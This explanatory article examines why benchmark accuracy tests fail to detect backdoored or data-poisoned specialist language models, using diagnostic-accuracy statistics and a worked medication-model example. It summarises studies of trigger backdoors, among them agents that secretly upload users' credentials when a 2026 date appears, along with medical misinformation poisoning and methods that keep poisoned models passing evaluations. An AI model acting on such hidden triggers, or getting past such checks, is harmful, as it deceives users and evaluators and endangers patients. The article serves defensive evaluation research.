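# Why standard accuracy tests miss backdoored specialist models

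## What is a backdoored specialist model, and what does an accuracy study measure?

A specialist model is a language model trained for one professional domain, such as medicine or programming. Most begin as general models. The developer then fine-tunes them, or trains them further, on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as medication notes or a firm's own code. People who choose between such models usually compare their accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an answer key.

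A backdoor undermines that comparison. It is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input meets a condition, called the trigger. The trigger can be a word, phrase, date, topic, named entity or wider context. Without it, the model behaves like one that has no backdoor, so a benchmark that doesn't contain the trigger measures only the model's normal behaviour. Medical researchers have long studied when doctors can trust a diagnostic test's measured performance, and their concepts fit AI models well once it is clear what counts as a case.

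### Backdoors and topic-wide poisoning

Backdoors usually come from poisoning, which means tampering with a model's training data or its weights (the learned numbers that determine its output) so that it learns something its owner did not intend. Two rates describe the result. Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on inputs without the trigger. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears. An attacker who wants to stay hidden needs both rates to be high.

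In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor triggered by a system date in 2026. They fine-tuned agents, models that act by issuing commands to a computer, on pairs of software-engineering conversations. The conversations in each pair were identical except that one had a 2026 date and included an extra command from the assistant that uploaded data to an outside store. The fine-tuned agents did the requested work whatever the date. When the year was 2026, they also sent off the user's credentials on at least 99.6% of requests, without mentioning it in their replies.

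Some poisoning has no trigger. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced 0.001% of the training tokens (word fragments) in a popular dataset, The Pile, with medical misinformation, and the resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors. The team's prompts were as short as the name of a medical concept followed by "treatment" or "risks", according to the paper's supplement. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, also changed models' answers across whole tasks without a trigger. After fine-tuning on poisoned answers to patient notes, OpenAI's GPT-4o recommended vaccination in 20.4% of cases, compared with 99.5% after fine-tuning on clean answers. It recommended dangerous drug combinations in 60.2% of cases after poisoned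 fine-tuning, compared with 0.5% after clean fine-tuning.

Anyone who asks about the topic can easily detect this kind of corruption. A few dozen ordinary questions about vaccines would have exposed Yang and colleagues' model. A trigger backdoor is harder to find because the condition that activates it may have nothing to do with the subject, so a tester can ask many questions about the right subject and get good answers. The distinction is less clear when the corrupted topic is very narrow. A model with false beliefs about one rarely prescribed drug and a model with a trigger on that drug's brand name both fail on a small fraction of inputs, and they look the same on a benchmark. A tester can tell them apart by replacing the brand name in the note with the generic name, which avoids the trigger but leaves the false belief about the drug in place.

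### How poison gets in, and how little it takes

Language models first learn from enormous collections of web text, during pretraining, and anyone can post comments on much of the web. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often such a comment would reach a training set. They found comment sections on 3.4% of pages in a sample from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They then replaced those comments with their own text offline and ran the pages through the extraction and filtering tools that developers use. They estimated that about 0.13% of attempted insertions would survive the whole process. That is small, but Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in one large modern training set.

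Fine-tuning a web-trained model on a hospital's own clean data may not remove such poison. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch with poison in 0.1% of the web text, then turned them into command-line agents through several rounds of clean training. When the trigger was a file path containing a certain company's name, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters (weights), produced a malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the triggered prompts. With a rare string of punctuation as the trigger, the figure was only 10.5%, so how well the poison survives depends a good deal on its design.

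Fine-tuning sets are smaller, and more people handle them. In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Healthcare AI Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical insider who slips 100 to 200 poisoned items into the 1,000 to 5,000 clinical examples a hospital uses to adapt a model. The model then favours certain drugs whenever subtle cues appear in a patient's history. They based the scenario on published security research and do not report an actual incident.

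The third route is through downloaded model files. Anyone can upload fine-tuned weights to a public repository, or an adapter, which is a small file of extra weights that modifies a base model. Pallakonda and colleagues observe that users routinely adopt these files because of their reported benchmark scores. Whoever published the files controlled the training data and the whole training procedure. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) names both poisoned datasets and poisoned model files as ways to make coding agents run an attacker's code. An attacker can also edit the weights directly, without using training data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports that changing 1.1% of a model's weights was enough to plant false biomedical facts. Poison can also arrive with benchmark data, as in *Adversarial Benchmarks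 and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), where the planted behaviour can raise the reported score.

Earlier work on pretraining had assumed that an attacker controls some percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to attack because they train on so much text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption at the largest scale to that date in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016%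 of the training tokens.

The pattern held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack success rate. They also measured near-trigger accuracy, the share of inputs with a similar but different trigger on which the model behaves normally. It stayed high, so a tester who guesses almost the right phrase will usually see nothing wrong.

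Printing gibberish is an easy thing to learn, and Souly and colleagues say themselves that more complex behaviours might need more data. They did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive realistic later training. Work since then suggests that the number depends on the behaviour, and that it is only roughly constant:

- Pallakonda and colleagues varied the poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 training runs. Nothing took hold below 750 poisoned examples, even where those 750 made up 49% of the data.
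- *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes an open model answer Michael in German. Among 100,000 clean examples it worked with 500 poisoned ones and failed with 400. Clean data was no mere filler here, since training on 100,000 poisoned examples alone produced the behaviour at a rate of 4% at most.

A few hundred to a thousand poisoned examples is a fair working figure for fine-tuning, so the insider with 100 to 200 in Abtahi and colleagues' scenario would have fallen short in both of these experiments. Poisoned examples may also be easier to notice in a fine-tuning set than in a web-sized corpus, where 250 documents are practically invisible. If 500 of 5,000 fine-tuning examples are poisoned, that is a tenth of the set, and a person reading it might well notice them. Topic-wide poisoning seems to follow a different rule, since the harmful recommendations in Yang and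 colleagues' experiments generally increased with the poisoned share of the fine-tuning set. This would be expected if the clean examples contradict the poisoned ones on the same kind of question, whereas a trigger keeps the two separate.

### Why specialist models are exposed

General-purpose models face the same attacks, but specialist models are harder to check for several reasons. One is that they have few public tests. Two separate studies, by Yang and colleagues and by Alber and colleagues, relied on the same three medical question sets: MedQA, PubMedQA and MedMCQA. By Alber and colleagues' counts, they used about 6,500 questions from these sets and two medical parts of a general benchmark. An attacker can read all of them beforehand and choose a trigger condition that none of them meets.

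Checking answers outside those sets takes an expert, because a layperson cannot tell a dangerous dose from a safe one. Alber and colleagues had to review hundreds of generated passages by hand to judge their harm, and a hospital model in daily use could produce that many in a short time. Abtahi and colleagues found that the validation usually required before a medical AI product reaches the market focuses on aggregate accuracy and does not include tests against deliberate attack.

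The natural comparison for a suspect model is a matched clean control, a model trained in the same way but without the poisoned examples. Pallakonda and colleagues could build one because they had written the training recipe. They judge such controls feasible for organisations that run model repositories but not for ordinary users. The general model that was fine-tuned into the specialist is a poor substitute, because fine-tuning changes so much. In the study's smaller model, clean fine-tuning alone raised accuracy on the agents' task from 57.3% to 87.7%. A change that large would hide any difference made by a backdoor.

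Professional vocabulary also contains many usable triggers. Early backdoor research favoured odd strings that no user would type, so an attacker had to insert the string into the input. Hu and colleagues instead used file paths that were already part of the victim's request, and the backdoor activated just as often on paths that had never appeared in the poisoned training data. Drug names could also serve as triggers in medicine. Alber and colleagues counted medical terms in The Pile and found that names of specific medications were among the rarest, far less common than words connected with depression or blood pressure. A rare brand name is unlikely to turn up in a test by chance, and filtering drug names out of the input would make a medication model useless.

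### The vocabulary of diagnostic accuracy

A diagnostic accuracy study compares an index test with a reference standard on the same cases. The index test is the test being studied, and the target condition is what it is meant to detect. The reference standard is the best available way of determining whether that condition is present. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021), a review, cites a study in which emergency clinicians used a simple compression ultrasound to look for blood clots in the deep veins of the leg. The simple scan was the index test, a clot was the target condition, and a full ultrasound examination of the leg was the reference standard. The simple scan found 70% of the clots and correctly gave a negative result for 89% of the legs without one.

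The table applies those two rates to 1,000 imaginary patients, of whom 200 have a clot.

| | Reference standard: clot | Reference standard: no clot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index test positive | 140 (true positives) | 88 (false positives) | 228 |
| Index test negative | 60 (false negatives) | 712 (true negatives) | 772 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the test flags, here 140 of 200, or 70%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it clears, 712 of 800, or 89%. Both are calculated down the columns, which separate true cases from non-cases. A doctor who has a test result reads along the rows, which separate positive results from negative ones. The positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct, 140 of 228, or 61%. The negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are correct, 712 of 772, or 92%.

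The likelihood ratio connects the two directions. It gives the factor by which a result multiplies the odds that the target condition is present:

- for a positive result, sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity) = 0.70 ÷ 0.11 ≈ 6.4
- for a negative result, (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity = 0.30 ÷ 0.89 ≈ 0.34

Before the scan, the odds of a clot are 200 to 800, or 0.25. A positive scan raises them to about 1.6, which is a probability of 61%. If only 20 patients in 1,000 had a clot, a scan with the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 14 true positives and about 108 false ones, and the positive predictive value would drop to 11%. Predictive values therefore depend on how common the condition is. Pavlou and colleagues point out that a study which recruits sick and healthy people separately cannot measure them directly, because the investigators have chosen the proportion of sick people.

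All of these numbers depend on three assumptions. If the cases don't resemble those met in practice, the result is spectrum bias. If the reference standard isn't applied to every case in the same way, the result is verification bias. If the reference standard is itself wrong, the numbers contain the error of an imperfect reference standard.

### Questions as cases and models as cases

In the ultrasound study, a case is a patient. With a language model, a case can be a single question, where the evaluator scores the model's answer (the item level), or a whole model, where the evaluator wants to know whether it is poisoned (the model level). Most confusion about benchmark scores comes from mixing up these two levels.

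| | Item level | Model level |
|---|---|---|
| Case | One question, such as a patient's note | One model |
| Index test | The model's answer | A procedure for spotting poisoned models |
| Target condition | What the question asks for, such as the right dose | Poisoning |
| Reference standard | An answer key or an expert's verdict | Knowledge of how the model came about |

Clean accuracy and attack success rate are item-level measures. A backdoor detector's sensitivity is a model-level measure, the share of poisoned models that the detector flags. An attack success rate of 99% doesn't indicate whether a detector will find the model, and a detector may flag 99% of poisoned models even if their backdoors rarely fire.

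A benchmark can measure a model's accuracy or serve as an index test for poisoning, and people confuse the two uses. A score from 1,000 questions rests on 1,000 cases when it measures how often a model answers ordinary questions correctly. But someone who takes a good score as a sign that the model is clean is using the whole benchmark as a single test for poisoning, and has examined only one case, the model itself. More questions would make the accuracy estimate more precise, but they would not show how many poisoned models score equally well, which the inference depends on. Finding that number requires a collection of poisoned and clean models whose history the researchers know.

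Such collections are small. Pallakonda and colleagues scored each of their models on 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 triggered conversations, which is ample at the item level, but their main comparison included only ten models, six poisoned and four not, all descended from two base models. The reference standard in a laboratory collection is close to perfect because the researchers planted the backdoors themselves. For a model from a public repository, probably only the person who uploaded it knows whether it has a backdoor. Predictive values are even harder to estimate because they depend on the share of models in circulation that carry a backdoor, which nobody knows. A laboratory collection can't supply that figure, since the researchers decide how many models to poison, much as investigators who recruit sick and healthy people separately decide how many of each to include.

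### The medication-model example

The calculations use an invented example. A hospital uses a language model that reads a patient's note and recommends a dose. To test it, the pharmacists draw 1,000 questions at random from the kind of notes the model processes in daily use and write an answer key.

The model exists in two versions. The clean version answers 85% of such questions correctly. The poisoned version gives the same answers, except that it recommends a dangerous dose whenever a note names one particular drug brand. That brand appears in 1 in 2,000 real notes. In the terms defined above, the brand name is the trigger, the clean accuracy is 85% and the attack success rate is 100%. The hospital has one of the two versions but does not know which.

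## Does a benchmark score separate poisoned models from clean ones?

A benchmark score can reveal poisoning only if poisoned models tend to score differently from clean ones by more than chance would produce. In the medication example, the difference is easy to work out because the two versions differ only on notes that name the drug brand. In real poisoning, training on bad examples might also make a model worse at ordinary questions, and an ordinary benchmark would then reveal the poisoning without containing the trigger. Several research groups have measured how much accuracy poisoned models lose.

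### The medication model's pass mark

The clean version answers 85% of notes correctly, and we can assume it does equally well on notes that name the brand. The poisoned version gets all of those notes wrong. Since the brand appears in 1 in 2,000 notes, the poisoned version's expected accuracy is lower by 0.85 ÷ 2,000, or about 0.04 percentage points, which brings it to 84.96%.

The score on any one set of 1,000 questions also depends on which notes the pharmacists happened to draw. The standard error gives the typical size of that chance variation:

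√(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.011, or 1.1 percentage points

Chance variation is therefore about 27 times as large as the effect of the backdoor.

If the hospital sets a pass mark that only 5% of clean models would miss by chance, the mark is 83.1%, which is 1.645 standard errors below 85%. A poisoned version would miss it 5.4% of the time. As a test for poisoning, the benchmark therefore has a specificity of 95% and a sensitivity of 5.4%. The likelihood ratio is 0.054 ÷ 0.05 ≈ 1.08 for a failing score and 0.946 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.996 for a passing one. Both are close to 1, the value at which a result gives no information about whether the model is poisoned.

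The table applies these rates to 100,000 imaginary models, of which 1% are poisoned.

| | Poisoned | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the pass mark | 54 | 4,950 | 5,004 |
| At or above the pass mark | 946 | 94,050 | 94,996 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Of the models that fail, 1.08% are poisoned, compared with 0.996% of those that pass. A hospital that began by putting the chance of poisoning at 1% would therefore still put it at about 1%, whatever the score. Moving the pass mark doesn't help either. If the hospital set it high enough to fail half of all clean models, only 51.5% of poisoned ones would fail.

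Poisoning would have to lower scores more for a failing score to be strong evidence of it. For a likelihood ratio of 10 at the same 5% false-alarm rate, half of the poisoned models would need to fail, which requires a drop of about 1.9 points in their expected score. Even then, a failing score would raise the hospital's estimated probability of poisoning from 1% to only about 9%. A loss of roughly two points on ordinary questions is a useful figure to compare with the experimental results.

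### Medical models trained on misinformation

Alber and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on medical models. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo write 50,000 false medical articles for less than $100. They then trained a clean baseline model and six poisoned ones from scratch, each with 1.3 billion parameters. The false articles made up 0.5% or 1% of the poisoned models' training text. A second round used models with 4 billion parameters and much smaller proportions of vaccine misinformation.

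The team measured ordinary medical ability with five sets of multiple-choice questions. Language models tend to favour options in certain positions in the list, so the team put the options in every possible order and averaged the model's probabilities. The last column below gives the standard error for a model that gets half the questions right, the accuracy at which chance variation is greatest.

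| Question set | Material | Questions | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical licensing exams | 1,273 | 1.4 |
| PubMedQA | Research abstracts | 500 | 2.2 |
| MedMCQA | Indian medical entrance exams | 4,183 | 0.8 |
| MMLU, clinical knowledge | General benchmark | 272 | 3.0 |
| MMLU, professional medicine | General benchmark | 265 | 3.1 |

Kowatek's *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, a partial repost of an Ars Technica article, quotes the team's finding that the poisoned models' performance was "comparable to control models" on all five benchmarks. On the two smallest, a five-point loss would still look like chance, but MedMCQA is large enough to reveal a loss of two or three points.

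The team did find more harm when it manually reviewed text written by the same models. According to Kowatek, when vaccine misinformation made up 0.01% of the training data, it led to wrong information in more than 10% of answers, and at 0.001%, more than 7% of answers were still harmful. In the supplement, Alber and colleagues describe 0.001% as the smallest dose that significantly raised the rate of harmful responses. At the larger doses in the first round, the poisoned models also wrote more harmful text about topics that the false articles had not targeted.

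There are a few likely reasons the exam scores didn't fall along with the quality of the text. MedMCQA covers more than 2,000 health topics, while the 50,000 false articles targeted only ten terms, with 5,000 articles for each. If 1% of an exam's questions were about vaccines and a poisoned model got an extra 10% of those wrong, its score would drop by only 0.1 percentage points. The format matters too, because a model can pick the right option from a list and still write something dangerous when it composes its own answer. The scores may also have had little room to fall. The 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on only 31.4 billion tokens, and models that small probably answer medical exam questions not much better than chance. This makes the matching scores weaker evidence about the far more capable models that hospitals would use today.

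Because this poison had no trigger, any user who asked about vaccines could get the false claims, yet the benchmarks did not detect them. Alber and colleagues proposed checking the model's outputs against a medical knowledge graph instead. Benchmarks also seem to miss direct edits to a model's weights. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, which covers 1,025 false biomedical facts, reports that the edited model maintained its performance on other biomedical tasks.

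Yang and colleagues report exam scores for a much stronger model, GPT-4o, which they fine-tuned for vaccine advice, drug prescribing and ordering diagnostic tests. For each task, they trained one model on clean answers and another on only poisoned answers. The table gives each pair's accuracy in percent, with the clean model first.

| Fine-tuning task | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
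| Vaccine advice | 81.9 → 78.9 | 73.6 → 69.9 | 64.3 → 62.3 |
| Drug prescribing | 80.8 → 80.2 | 73.1 → 71.7 | 67.7 → 61.2 |
| Diagnostic tests | 80.2 → 81.5 | 72.4 → 72.7 | 61.6 → 64.3 |

Yang and colleagues describe the scores as being at the same level. That is right for diagnostic tests, where the poisoned model did slightly better on all three sets, but it is harder to accept for the other two tasks. A single MedMCQA score has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 1.0. The vaccine model lost 3.7 points, nearly four times that. The drug model lost 6.5 points on PubMedQA, about three times the standard error of that difference. The choice of questions alone would rarely produce gaps this large.

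The scores are still not a good test for poisoning. On PubMedQA, the three clean models scored between 61.6% and 67.7%, and the poisoned drug model scored 61.2%, only 0.4 points below the lowest clean model. On MedMCQA, the two lowest of the six scores both belong to poisoned models, but that would happen one time in five if the models were ranked at random. Checking three question sets also makes it more likely that at least one will show a pattern by chance. Each table entry comes from a single training run, so nobody can say how much of a gap the poison caused.

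The poisoning was also about as heavy as possible, since every answer in the poisoned fine-tuning sets was bad. An attacker who wants a rare trigger would use mostly clean examples, which help maintain ordinary performance.

### Backdoored models and their clean controls

In a small experiment with image classifiers, random labelling errors could lower accuracy much more than a backdoor did. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, trained three standard classifiers on 8,000 pictures of handwritten digits and tested them on 2,000 others. When they gave up to 20% of the training pictures random wrong labels, the accuracy of the worst-affected classifier fell from 90.1% to 83.0%. To create a backdoor, they instead stamped a small white square on some of the training pictures and labelled all of these as zero. Accuracy on ordinary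 pictures then fell by at most 1.15 points, and in a few cases rose slightly, but the square made the classifiers answer "zero" at least 98.6% of the time. On pictures of clothing, which are harder to classify, the backdoor lowered accuracy by at most 3.3 points.

With the square as a trigger, a classifier can learn "square means zero" and handle other pictures nearly as before. Random wrong labels give it no such way to separate affected pictures from the rest, so the damage is more general, but even general damage doesn't always show in the score. One of the three classifiers, a random forest, never lost more than 0.75 points from wrong labels on either kind of picture.

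For language models, the largest set of comparisons comes from Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*. They fine-tuned backdoors into six chat models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and released about 800 backdoored models in all. The backdoors had four aims:

- to stop the model refusing harmful requests
- to make its answers strongly negative in tone
- to make it label harmful requests as safe
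- to make it negative about one named person

Some triggers were a single word such as "pls" or a phrase about the year, and others were a style of writing or any mention of the person in question. Each training set combined triggered requests with bad responses, untriggered requests with good responses, and everyday instructions with normal answers. The last two parts taught the model to behave well without the trigger. For most of the models, 10% of the training examples were poisoned.

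For every configuration, Hughes and colleagues also trained a matched clean control on the second and third parts alone. They compared accuracy on four general benchmarks: ARC (school science questions), HellaSwag and Winogrande (common sense), and TruthfulQA (questions designed to elicit popular falsehoods). For every kind of attack they plotted, the backdoored models' mean accuracy was within roughly 2.5% of the clean controls'.

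This is the most direct evidence that backdoors don't affect ordinary scores, because each backdoored model has a clean counterpart with nearly the same training. However, the controls trained on slightly fewer examples, which could account for a small part of any difference. More importantly, many of the backdoors failed. Even the strongest backdoor for negative tone worked on only 5% of triggered inputs in the 7-billion-parameter model and 8% in the 70-billion-parameter model. A model with a failed backdoor may well score like its control simply because it learned little that was new, so including such models could make backdoors seem to affect scores less than they do. Averaging only the models whose backdoors work would be more informative.

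The benchmarks were general, and none of the backdoors concerned medicine. There is no obvious reason why a drug-name trigger would show more clearly in a medication model's benchmark score, but neither of the medical experiments above tested such a trigger.

### Scores that did move

The four-benchmark average hides a larger change in TruthfulQA. Accuracy on that benchmark differed from the clean control by up to 10%, while the other three stayed within about 2.5%. Backdoors that switched off refusals lowered the TruthfulQA score, and those that made the model negative raised it. Hughes and colleagues conclude that basic monitoring of benchmark scores can serve as a defence.

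This argument has some merit. The largest gap among many models is always partly luck, but luck is a weaker explanation when each kind of attack shifts scores in a consistent direction. Training a model on gloomy, critical answers may also plausibly make it less likely to endorse popular myths, though the study did not test that explanation. If it is right, the signal comes from a side effect of the planted behaviour on related questions. A backdoor that makes a model give the wrong dose for one drug might have no such side effect on TruthfulQA.

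A pass mark catches only models that score too low, but poisoning can also raise a score. A model poisoned to be negative could get a better TruthfulQA score than its clean control, and a buyer comparing the two would prefer the poisoned one. A tester therefore has to treat unusually high scores as suspicious as well as unusually low ones, which requires knowing what the normal score would have been.

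Hughes and colleagues also tried to make backdoors harder to notice by penalising the model during training whenever it processed untriggered inputs differently from the original model. For the negative-tone backdoor, this worked in several of the smaller models, which reached attack success rates of 79% to 93% at 1 billion and 4 billion parameters. It failed in the 8-billion-parameter model, whose HellaSwag accuracy fell to 25%, compared with about 78% for the clean control. Any benchmark would have exposed that model, but its backdoor rarely worked anyway, with an attack success rate of at most 1%.

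In *When the World Lies*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in world models, which are learned simulators that predict how a scene will change after an action. A separate controller uses those predictions to decide what a robot should do. The team poisoned world models so that a visual trigger, such as a red patch in the camera image, steered the controller towards an action the attacker chose. They then compared four poisoned models with seven clean ones from independent training runs, using checks a buyer might run on ordinary data, such as how accurately the model reconstructs an image and predicts the next one.

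Three of the four poisoned models fell within the normal range of the clean ones on every measure, and the fourth was a clear outlier. As a test for poisoning, the buyer's checks therefore had a sensitivity of 25%, though with so few models the 95% confidence interval runs from below 1% to about 81%. The checks raised no false alarms, but the seven clean models had themselves set the normal range, so they could hardly fall outside it. The poisoned models were slightly worse as a group, with a median reconstruction error of 1.03 (in thousandths), compared with 0.87 for the clean models. A study with forty poisoned models might well establish a real average difference, but that difference would still not be enough to classify most individual models.

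Results on the robots' tasks were also mixed. A simulated two-legged walker scored 961 with a poisoned world model and 958 with a clean one. A simulated four-legged walker scored 519 with a poisoned world model and 697 with a clean one, a loss of about a quarter. That difference is far larger than the variation between repeated runs, which was about 20 to 30 points. Riaño and colleagues point out that the four-legged walker has twelve joints for the attack to control, compared with six on the two-legged walker.

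A trigger that is too faint can also lower a poisoned model's score on ordinary inputs. In one task, a robot arm reached its goal in 81% of attempts with the clean world model, and did equally well with a poisoned model whose trigger was a fairly strong pattern of noise over the image. When the team made the noise so faint that triggered and ordinary images were hard to tell apart, success on ordinary images dropped to 45% on average and varied enormously between runs. If a model can't distinguish triggered inputs from the rest, the planted behaviour also appears in ordinary use, where a standard test can find it. A drug's brand name avoids this problem as a trigger, because a model can easily tell it from other words.

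### Clean controls and ordinary variation

Each of these signals is visible only by comparison with a clean model. A TruthfulQA score of 50% is not suspicious in itself, and neither is a walking score of 519. The medication example gave the clean version's accuracy, 85%, but a real hospital doesn't have that figure. If its model scores 83%, the reason could be a backdoor, a mediocre training recipe or a batch of difficult notes.

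The clean model used for comparison has to closely match the poisoned one. Yang and colleagues' poisoned drug model scored 6.5 points lower on PubMedQA than their clean drug model, but only 0.4 points lower than their clean model for diagnostic tests, which had the same base model and patient notes but a different task. A tester who had only the second comparison would have found nothing unusual. Yang and colleagues had the same problem when they examined the models' weights. In Llama-3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, the weights added by poisoned fine-tuning tended to be larger than those added by clean fine-tuning, but they note that without a baseline it is hard to say whether one model's weights are unusually large.

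A single matched control isn't enough either, because two clean training runs produce different models and scores when the order of the examples and the random starting values differ. To interpret a gap between suspect and control, the tester has to know how large these ordinary differences are. Riaño and colleagues trained seven clean world models for this reason. The poisoned model's predictions drifted slightly further from reality over several steps, but the tester couldn't distinguish this from the variation between clean runs without a paired clean reference. Hughes and colleagues trained a control for each configuration, but they don't report how much TruthfulQA scores vary among clean controls that differ only by chance. Until someone measures that variation, the false-alarm rate of a TruthfulQA check is unknown.

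Ordinary variation between training runs also limits what a longer benchmark can achieve. Suppose the true accuracy of clean medication models, retrained from scratch, typically varies by 1 point. Combined with the 1.1 points of chance variation from the questions, this gives a typical spread of 1.5 points. The pass mark must then drop to 82.5%, and the likelihood ratio of a failing score falls from 1.08 to 1.06. Even if the pharmacists could write unlimited questions, which would remove the chance variation from the questions, the variation between training runs would remain. The likelihood ratio would then be about 1.09, which is no more useful to the hospital.

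Ordinary buyers can seldom make matched controls. Hughes and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that a defender has a trusted clean reference model, and they design their search for triggers to work without one. Their TruthfulQA signal, however, comes from comparing a model with a clean reference. The signal is therefore more useful to a developer who suspects tampering in a dataset and can retrain without the suspect part than to a hospital that has downloaded a finished model.

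Because the benchmarks are public, an attacker can score a backdoored model before releasing it. An attacker who had trained four world models like those of Riaño and colleagues could have discarded the outlier and published one of the other three, and would have had no use for an 8-billion-parameter model that scored 25% on HellaSwag. Laboratory collections include such failures because researchers report everything they train. The poisoned models that reach users have probably passed the attacker's own checks, so benchmarks are likely to catch a smaller share of them than of poisoned models in the laboratory.

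## Do the test questions include the cases on which the model fails?

Spectrum bias arises when the cases in a test differ from those in real use, and it can make a score badly wrong even when the answer key is perfect. Medical researchers have measured it in many everyday diagnostic tests. Testing a backdoored model is an extreme example, because the benchmark may include none of the cases on which the model was made to fail.

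### Spectrum bias in medicine

The idea goes back to a 1978 article in which Ransohoff and Feinstein observed that a clinical study can misrepresent how a test will perform in practice if the study includes too narrow a range of people with or without the disease (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016, *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*).

*Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests* (1992) gives an example from medicine, in which laboratory staff tested 366 adults for urinary tract infections with dipsticks, strips that change colour in urine. The patients' doctors had already noted their symptoms and estimated the chance of an infection. The dipstick detected 92% of infections among the 107 patients whom the doctors thought more likely than not to have one, but only 56% (with a wide margin of error) among the other 259. A study that enrolled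 only patients with obvious symptoms would have reported the 92%, and doctors who relied on it would have missed many infections in patients with few symptoms.

Usher-Smith and colleagues say the effect arises because many diseases are a matter of degree. A test with some measurement error mostly misclassifies people near the line between sick and well, so a sample with few such people makes the test look better than it is. They imagine evaluating a pregnancy test in an antenatal clinic, where nearly everyone is either definitely pregnant or a friend or relative who almost certainly isn't, and hardly anyone is in the first days of pregnancy.

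Researchers often get this kind of sample from a case-control design, in which they recruit people with the disease separately from people without it. Pavlou and colleagues call the two groups "the sickest of the sick" and the "healthiest of the healthy". They add that developers still typically use the design for the first validation of AI systems that read medical scans, because it is convenient.

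Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999) measured how study design biases accuracy estimates in *Empirical evidence of design-related bias in studies of diagnostic tests*, which covers 184 studies of 218 tests. They used the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the likelihood ratio of a positive result divided by that of a negative one. For the leg ultrasound described earlier, it is 6.4 ÷ 0.34, or about 19. Studies with a separate control group overestimated this ratio by a factor of 3.0 on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.0 to 4.5. An error of that size could make the ultrasound, with its 70% sensitivity and 89% specificity, look like a test with 85% and 91%, so it would appear to miss 15% of clots instead of 30%. *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* also found consistent evidence that case-control designs and the severity of disease affect accuracy estimates.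 Such biases generally affected sensitivity more than specificity.

Researchers disagree about whether to call this "spectrum bias" or "spectrum effect". Mulherin and Miller (2002) and Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer "spectrum effect" because a difference in a test's performance between groups is not in itself an error. For example, a sensitivity of 92% is the right figure for patients with obvious symptoms.

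Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, call it an effect when sensitivity or specificity varies between groups, and a bias when the likelihood ratios vary too. In that case, a doctor who uses the overall figures will misjudge an individual patient's risk. In their data on 1,781 women, the cervical smear test had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 94% in routine screening, compared with 93% and 60% in referral clinics. A positive smear multiplied the odds of disease by 12.3 in screening and by 2.3 in the clinics.

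For a backdoored model, the choice of term makes little practical difference. A score of 85% correctly describes the medication model's answers to notes without the trigger, but the hospital makes an error when it applies that score to notes that name the brand.

### How much of a failure an average shows

Studies of medical tests tend to report weighted averages over broad populations, while a doctor usually needs the figure for one patient's subgroup. *Spectrum bias*, an article written from a general practitioner's point of view, makes this complaint, and it applies equally to benchmark scores. Let q be the share of test questions that contain the trigger, a the accuracy on questions without it, and b the accuracy on questions with it. Then:

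measured accuracy = (1 − q)a + qb = a − q(a − b)

The backdoor lowers the model's accuracy from a to b on questions that contain the trigger. If those questions make up a fraction q of the test, the overall score falls by only q(a − b). For the medication model, a is 85% and b is 0, so the score falls by 85q percentage points.

| Share of triggered questions (q) | Expected number in 1,000 | Measured accuracy | Visible loss (points) |
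|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 85% | 0 |
| 0.05% | 0.5 | 84.96% | 0.04 |
| 5% | 50 | 80.75% | 4.25 |

The middle row represents the hospital's own test, since the brand appears in 1 in 2,000 notes. If 5% of the questions mentioned the brand, the benchmark would be a good test for this backdoor, because about 97% of poisoned versions would score below the pass mark of 83.1%, compared with 5% of clean ones.

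If the trigger's share in the test differs from its share in real use, the score is off by the difference between those shares multiplied by a − b. For a public benchmark that never mentions the brand, this error is 0.04 points, so the score is close to overall accuracy, but the benchmark can't measure b. The hospital's own sample represents its notes well but contains only half a triggered note on average, too few to estimate b. If one does appear, it adds one wrong answer to the 150 or so that the clean version would also get wrong.

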